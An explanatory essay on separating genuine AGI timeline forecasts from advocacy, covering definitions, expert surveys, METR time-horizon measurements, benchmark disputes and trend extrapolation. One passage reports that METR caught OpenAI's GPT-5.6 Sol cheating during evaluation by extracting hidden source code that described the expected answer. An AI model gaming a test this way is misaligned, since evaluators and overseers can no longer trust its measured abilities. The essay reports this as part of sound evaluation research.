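# Telling forecast from advocacy in near-term AGI timeline predictions

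## What a timeline forecast claims and what counts as advocacy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people do. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or some stated step towards it. Over the past five years, expert timelines have moved from the middle of the century towards the present, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy institute RAND. A near-term prediction puts substantial probability on AGI within about five years. Company heads, trend analysts, investors and campaigners make such predictions, and many stand to gain if others believe them.

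### Two dates that look incompatible

Two figures from the spring of 2026 seem to contradict each other. One comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026): the median expert on the institute's panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers expects AGI in 2050. The other is Daniel Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts with a small group, the AI Futures Project, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) his median was mid-2028. (In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier still.)

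The two dates are for different events. Kokotajlo's is for an "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The panel's is for a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. An AI that wrote all of a company's software but could not do a tax adviser's job would meet Kokotajlo's milestone but not the panel's.

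The 2050 figure also carries a condition. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the halfway date on the assumption that it does. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the date at which the plain odds reach 50% falls some years later. The same sum works at the early end: the panel's 25% by 2039 becomes about 20%. (Multiplying medians from separate questions is rough, but the direction is right.)

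Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls "AGI". Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for this, as of January 2026, as December 2030. The April update moved it about a year and a half earlier, to around the middle of 2029. This definition is much closer to the panel's target, but the two dates are still about twenty years apart. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often disagree widely even when they share a definition.

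### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Most" leaves open which work counts and how much of it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone without defining the term. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the era of AGI might be starting, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Nobody can check that hint without knowing which definition he had in mind.

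Survey researchers have been more exact. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Physical tasks count. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service.
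- Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. One would expect the two dates to be nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks and both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". In the newest round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

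Changing the wording moved the date by 69 years in one survey and 56 in the next. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents who got the occupations question had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. People arguing for an early date and people arguing for a late one can therefore both cite the same paper as expert support.

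Secondary accounts can blur these definitions further. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that large language models did the primary drafting of their review, describe HLMI in one chapter as AI able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but the review applies it to the results of Grace and colleagues, whose definition is much more demanding. The review also says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which respondents to the original question were told to leave out. A reader who relied on the review would mistake the 69 years for the delay between inventing a machine and putting it to use.

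Someone must eventually rule on whether a forecast event has happened, so forecasting platforms write resolution criteria, the conditions that settle a question. On Metaculus, which pools its users' probabilities, the median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions. Checkable conditions have to be narrow, and narrow conditions are easier to meet, so dates from such platforms are probably earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions.

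The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists, so strictly speaking, they are predicting one another's future opinions, not the arrival of AGI itself. This difference is easy to miss, and the institute revised the report it announced in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected that it had presented answers to an earlier question of this kind as plain probabilities of the event.

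Under a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026 thought so. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is too small to reveal much about researchers in general, but it does show that people who work in the field can honestly give answers as different as "AGI in 2026" and "AGI in 2050".

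### Capability, deployment, transformation

Even a precise definition leaves open how far into the world the AI must have reached. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability exists** when the first system with the ability runs somewhere, most likely inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment** comes when people use that ability in widely available products and ordinary work.
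- **Transformation** begins when productivity, employment, national security or relations between states measurably change.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, while economists usually forecast the last. In the review's example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The length of the gaps is disputed. In American manufacturing, electrification raised productivity across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own rollout. The two figures from spring 2026 also refer to different stages. A company could have an automated coder for months before outsiders knew of it, while the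 panel counts AGI only once it is on sale.

### A forecast is a spread of probabilities

A complete timeline forecast gives the probability that AGI will arrive by each date, such as 2028 or 2035, and the probability that it will arrive much later or never. A single year summarizes that distribution, and different summaries of the same distribution can be years apart.

Timeline forecasts are commonly summarized by the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, or the mode, the single most likely year. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The mode is 2027, and the median is the end of 2030. This forecaster could accurately say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI or that there is an 84% chance it won't arrive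 that year. Timelines often have this lopsided shape because far more time lies after the most likely year than between now and then.

*AI 2027*, a detailed story of an AI takeoff that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, shows how a forecast's most likely year can be confused with its median. The group regarded 2027 as at or near the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When they published a new model, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers reported that the group had put back its date. The AI Futures Project objected that these articles had compared its old most likely year with new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years, but comparing the new median with 2027 made the delay look a year longer. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and the year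 in the title makes the mistake easier to make.

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its summary. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The project had not been clear about this before, and some of its forecasters had assumed the opposite of what its published notes implied. Under the announced assumption, a law that delayed AGI by five years would not count against the forecasts.

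Statements from company heads are often much less complete. BlueDot Impact (2025), an organisation that runs courses on AI, collected several. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "confident" of very powerful capabilities within two to three years. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might come within "thousands of days", which could mean anything from about five and a half years (2,000 days) to nearly twenty-five (9,000 days).

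### Statements that resemble forecasts

Much of what circulates as a timeline prediction is something else. The kinds are easier to tell apart with an example of each:

- **Forecast.** The expert panel's 25% chance of AGI by 2039, given that it arrives before 2100. It states an event, a date, a probability and a condition.
- **Scenario.** *AI 2027* follows one course of events in detail. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the particular goals that the story gives its AIs at perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Some details of such a story will almost certainly turn out wrong, and that alone is no mark against it.
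- **Company target.** In its charter, OpenAI undertakes to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". This describes an aim and gives no odds. A target with a date would not give any either, since managers can set dates they half expect to miss.
- **Promise.** In the same charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.
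- **Policy recommendation.** Sarma and colleagues advise the American government to include early AGI in its contingency planning, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

The promise is an odd case, because a forecast sets it off. OpenAI would have to judge a rival's chances, and a high estimate would oblige it to give up the race. That gives the company a reason to find the rival's odds low, whatever it says about its own. (Altman does not repeat the promise in the principles of April 2026.)

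People can have reasons to act on early AGI dates that have nothing to do with how likely those dates are. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people should focus on short timelines partly because work aimed at them has more leverage, since less will have changed by then and the risk is greater. That is a sensible way to choose a project, but someone who hears only the recommendation to "focus on the next few years" may mistake it for a prediction.

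### Advocacy, and three questions to keep apart

A statement is advocacy when someone makes it to bring about a decision, such as an investment, a law or a pause, whether or not it is honest or accurate. Forecasts of late dates can be advocacy too, as when someone says "AGI is decades away" to get legislators to drop a bill.

One sentence can therefore be a sincere forecast and advocacy at once, and its use as advocacy doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it believes that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress "within the next few years". The prediction is vague, but it may well be sincere. It also supports the company's argument that its researchers need such systems to speed up alignment research, and that faster progress makes public coordination more important. BlueDot Impact's review of the arguments for early and late AGI is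 fairly balanced, and it ends by calling the world "drastically underprepared" and inviting the reader to take BlueDot's course. Lifland says his group wrote a story partly because a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

Disputes about timelines go astray when people use the answer to one question as the answer to another. Three need separate treatment.

Who gains from a claim affects how carefully to check it and which other claims the speaker may have left out. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this concern about herself in an interview series about AI risk. Asked about marketing, she invited viewers to be suspicious because the laboratory pays her. But the people a laboratory pays are also the ones who see its unreleased systems, so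 speakers with an interest in a claim often have better information about it too.

A forecaster with a strong interest in the outcome can still publish the data, assumptions and steps behind a forecast, so that others can rerun the calculation with their own numbers. The AI Futures Project does this while also publishing policy plans, and it acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen estimates that favored their existing views. Readers can't check a year named on a hunch in the same way, even if it comes from a professor with no stake in the outcome.

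We can't know whether a forecast came true until its date has passed, and even then one outcome seldom shows how good the forecaster is. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027 has not been refuted if 2028 begins without it, and someone who was certain of 2027 and proved right may have been lucky. Telling skill from luck takes many predictions, with their probabilities written down beforehand. A prediction with no date or no agreed definition of the event can't be checked.

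## The measurements that near-term predictions start from

Most near-term predictions start from a series of past measurements. The most common is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures time horizons. The AI Futures Project has called METR's work "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", which Nathan Witkin disputes in *Against the METR graph*. Other predictions use benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, company revenue, or AI companies' reports about AI speeding up their own research.

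### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete self-contained computer tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times (usually six or eight), and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

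For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

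The formula gives a hypothetical model with an h of two hours and a β of 1 an 80% chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task, 50% at a two-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to seven and a half minutes.

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first tested it. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

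In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The first five rows below are the estimates METR published with the new suite, and the last row is from spring 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
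| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. The intervals therefore account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors in the task lengths or uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

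### Where the data run thin

Near-term predictions depend most on the newest models, but METR has the least data on the long tasks that would test them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just 5 of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates, and no task is longer than 30 hours. According to METR's analysis, about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

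A modelling mistake made matters worse until 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, and for such a model a flatter curve reaches the 50% line at a longer task length. Correcting this cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, METR reported, and changed earlier models' less. (The first five rows of the table predate the correction.)

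The researcher who explained the correction went on to try other defensible choices. Claude Opus 4.6 moved most, since it sits closest to the edge of the suite:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, about 15% of the suite, lowers its horizon from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. A handful of machine-learning research tasks account for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
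- Adjusting for noise in the task lengths lowers it to 7 h 38 min, though the size of this adjustment is itself very uncertain.
- Giving the model a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did, lowers it to about 9 hours. The curve no longer has to flatten to allow for stray failures on easy tasks.

All three results fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) presented that interval alongside a warning from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

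Because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even a consistent error in estimating the long ones would hardly change the growth rate over several years, but it could badly distort the rate over the last year. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that if METR systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. The chart is good evidence that horizons have grown by orders of magnitude since 2019, but much weaker evidence about how fast they are growing now.

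The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time, and found that tasks hardly get harder between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

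### What a time horizon does not show

About nine months after the original paper of March 2025, METR published a note by one of the main authors on what readers had got wrong. Several of the points bear directly on AGI dates:

- A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work unattended for four hours. It describes how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish them much faster than people do.
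- Horizons in other kinds of work can be far shorter. On tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. The author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
- Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.
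- The human testers come to each task cold, like a new hire. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.
- Most human projects that last months involve other people, and none of METR's tasks do. Nobody has settled what a "three-year horizon" would mean.

Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sampling problem only slightly weakens the evidence for a trend, since slow testers would lengthen every horizon by about the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged, unless they were especially slow on long tasks.

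The complaint about the tasks is harder to answer, and METR concedes much of it. A computer program must be able to score every task, and AI companies can train their models heavily on such tasks. Performance on them may then improve faster than performance on work that a program can't score. When METR's researchers judged some of the output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the models did substantially worse.

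METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, tries to fill both gaps. The suite now has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by *The Information* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have reached about one human working week on the longer tasks.

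Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the best recent designs, by models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Forecasters don't yet have a comparable curve to extend for this kind of work, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in it to remain hard to establish.

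METR has no product that a steep curve would help it sell. It gets most of its money from private philanthropies, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The companies do benefit from a steep curve, and they compete to top METR's chart, which investors watch closely. METR also depends on them for access. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

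METR's staff want the world to take AI risk seriously, and an alarming chart helps that cause. The organisation grew out of an AI safety non-profit and shares a building with the AI Futures Project. But METR has also published a correction that lowered its most famous numbers and a long list of reasons not to read too much into them.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks eventually become saturated. The leading models solve nearly all the problems, so their scores bunch together at the top and the benchmark can no longer measure progress. Benchmark makers then write harder problems, but scores on the new set can't be directly compared with scores on the old one.

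Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine results from different benchmarks on one scale. A statistical model gives every benchmark a difficulty and every AI a single ability score, and adjusts both until the predicted results match the actual ones. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may share no informative benchmark, but they can be compared through the models and benchmarks between them. This lets the index keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks become too easy to distinguish new models. The index is still only as broad as the benchmarks that go into it, most of which have answers that a program can check. Its points also have no natural unit, so the index doesn't define a score at which an AI would count as AGI.

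Forecasters therefore convert ECI points into time horizons. The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each increase of about five ECI points. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is a useful guess for models METR hasn't tested, but it isn't an independent measurement of performance on long tasks, and it has the weaknesses of both scales.

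Companies also choose which scores to show. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it displayed results on nine benchmarks, one of them its own. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged the selection somewhat flattering. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at its most expensive setting, led an index by the outside firm Artificial Analysis, and the top models tied at one setting lower. Thezvi also found that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often misread what the user had asked for. A model can score high on well-posed problems and still fail in this way, and the failure would matter a great deal for an AI that had to do most intellectual work.

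### The FrontierMath and Llama 4 episodes

A company can be too involved in a benchmark used to measure its own models, as OpenAI was with FrontierMath. This is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. That December, OpenAI reported that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was paying.

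Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did train on it, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, set out who owned what, and put together a group of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get. When Epoch tested the released o3 itself in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The lower score shows how much a result can depend on who runs the test and how. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's earlier score was false, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test.

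In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the public couldn't download it. When the site added the version that Meta had released, it came in around 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the votes and answers for inspection and tightened their rules on what companies may submit.

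The remedies were similar: holding back some of the answers, testing the product that customers get, and disclosing who paid. These measures protect later scores only where benchmark makers apply them, and companies still run many of the tests they cite in their launch announcements.

### Computing power and revenue

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Companies seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it from the chips used and the training time. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that compute for the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Compute measures effort, and it is relevant to AGI only because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. It can't show whether the next increase will produce the abilities that are still missing.

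OpenAI has proposed a measure that is closer to the result of training. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others could use it to follow progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A falling line would show that training is still improving this prediction. Nobody has established what perplexity corresponds to AGI, and OpenAI is reporting on its own models.

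Revenue is harder to tune for than a benchmark because customers are spending their own money. But it also moves with prices, marketing and the number of customers, and a company can earn a great deal from a tool that does one job well. Private companies' figures mostly reach the public through executives and leaks, often while the company is raising money. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and audited accounts should make its figures more trustworthy. Those figures will still measure demand for AI products, which is only indirect evidence of general ability.

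### What AI companies report about AI doing AI research

Many near-term predictions depend on AI speeding up AI research, and most of the evidence for this comes from the AI companies themselves. Google and Anthropic publish the share of their code that AI writes, and Anthropic also publishes the share of its research work that Claude "leads". Each company defines what it measures, does the counting and decides when to release the number. AI could write a large share of a company's code and still speed up research only modestly, because people may still spend their days deciding what to build and checking the AI's work.

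Staff impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, employees who used the company's most capable unreleased model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Employees had answered with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

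METR had seen the polls because Anthropic let four METR researchers study the company from August to the end of October 2026. Their report of 5 November is the closest thing yet to an outside check on these claims. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, a share that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as highly uncertain. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

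METR itself listed reasons why the figure might mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The figure could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. The clearest sign of acceleration depends on models the public has never seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that, from public models alone, one could fairly argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

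Others read the same curve differently. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and who leave open how much AI contributed. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, but training compute is only one of the inputs.

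Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it was confidential and could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could check a company whose cooperation it needs. The result deserves more weight than a company's own claim, since outsiders saw the data and published their doubts, but less than a study that others could repeat.

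METR has also tried to measure research ability from outside, by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher would achieve equal improvement; below it, the AI would achieve more for the same money. METR chose a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The result is far more modest than the staff polls, though it covers only one task, which was already highly optimised, and newer models may do better.

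The least flattering results come from OpenAI and Google, which have begun to publish how often their AIs succeed at tasks set by their own employees. On Naam's reading, the AIs succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that convert the ECI into METR's horizon are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. A company has little reason to invent a result like that, so it is more believable than most self-reported figures.

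Some of the gap arises because companies and METR time jobs against different people. An expert who knows the code may finish a job up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so the same job can count as 15 minutes inside a company and more than two hours on METR's scale. Even the full factor of ten leaves a three- or fourfold difference unexplained, and researchers disagree about what the remainder means. A forecaster's choice of starting point has a large effect because the converted benchmark figures and the companies' own records are about five doublings apart.

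## How a trend line becomes a date

To turn measurements like these into a date, a forecaster has to choose the measure to extend, the stretch of past data to fit, the kind of curve, and the value that will count as arrival. The rest is arithmetic. If the measure doubles at a steady pace,

date = start date + doubling time × log2(threshold / present value)

The base-2 logarithm of the remaining growth factor is the number of doublings still needed. A measure that has to grow eightfold needs three doublings, so with a doubling time of four months it reaches the target in a year.

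### From twelve hours to a working month

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR estimates its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. If the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to double log2(167/12) = 3.80 times. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three windows: 88.6 days for models released since 2024, 130.8 days since 2023 and 196.5 days since 2019. At the shortest doubling time, the horizon reaches a working month in 337 days, on 8 January 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours needs 7.38 doublings, which take 654 days at the same rate and end on 21 November 2027.

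Requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers the starting value. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, so the calculation starts 3.4 doublings further back. The table uses the same doubling times for both horizons because METR reports that they have followed very similar trends.

| Threshold and success rate | Since 2024 (88.6 days) | Since 2023 (130.8 days) | Since 2019 (196.5 days) |
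|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working month, 80% | November 2027 | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| Working year, 50% | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Working year, 80% | September 2028 | December 2029 | November 2031 |

The dates span almost five years, although they all start from one model and use METR's own doubling times.

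An error in the present value shifts every date on a given trend by the same amount. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. On the fastest trend, starting from the low end would make each 50% date about four months later, and starting from the high end would make it about seven months earlier. An error in the doubling time shifts a date more the further away the threshold is, because it applies to every doubling.

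The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exactly known, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is about three and a half months of growth on the fastest trend. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

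The present value can also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts, so anyone extending a trend line from Sol would first have to decide what counts as a success.

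### How far back to look

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. A few months later, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Progress had sped up somewhat, but the fastest course that ryan_greenblatt had thought plausible would have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

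A short window suits a forecaster who thinks something changed permanently in 2024, but it contains fewer models, so each one affects the trend line more. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which by itself spreads the date when the 50% time horizon reaches a working year from April 2028 to May 2029. METR published no interval for the 88.6-day figure. The longest window has a different weakness, since METR never ran the earliest models on its new tasks and had to join their old estimates to the new ones.

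Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR switched to a new task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the better suite is worth the break in the series. For a forecaster who uses the trend since 2024, the switch moves the 50% working-year date five months earlier, from April 2028 to November 2027.

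The personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 49 days from a very short window, the 56 days between the releases of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Its preferred curve had a doubling time of about 77 days and falling. On that curve, AIs would reach a 60-hour horizon, which the newsletter equated with the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, in July 2026. METR has since corrected the Opus 4.6 figure the newsletter used from 14.5 hours to 12. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, has reportedly reached a horizon of only about one working week.

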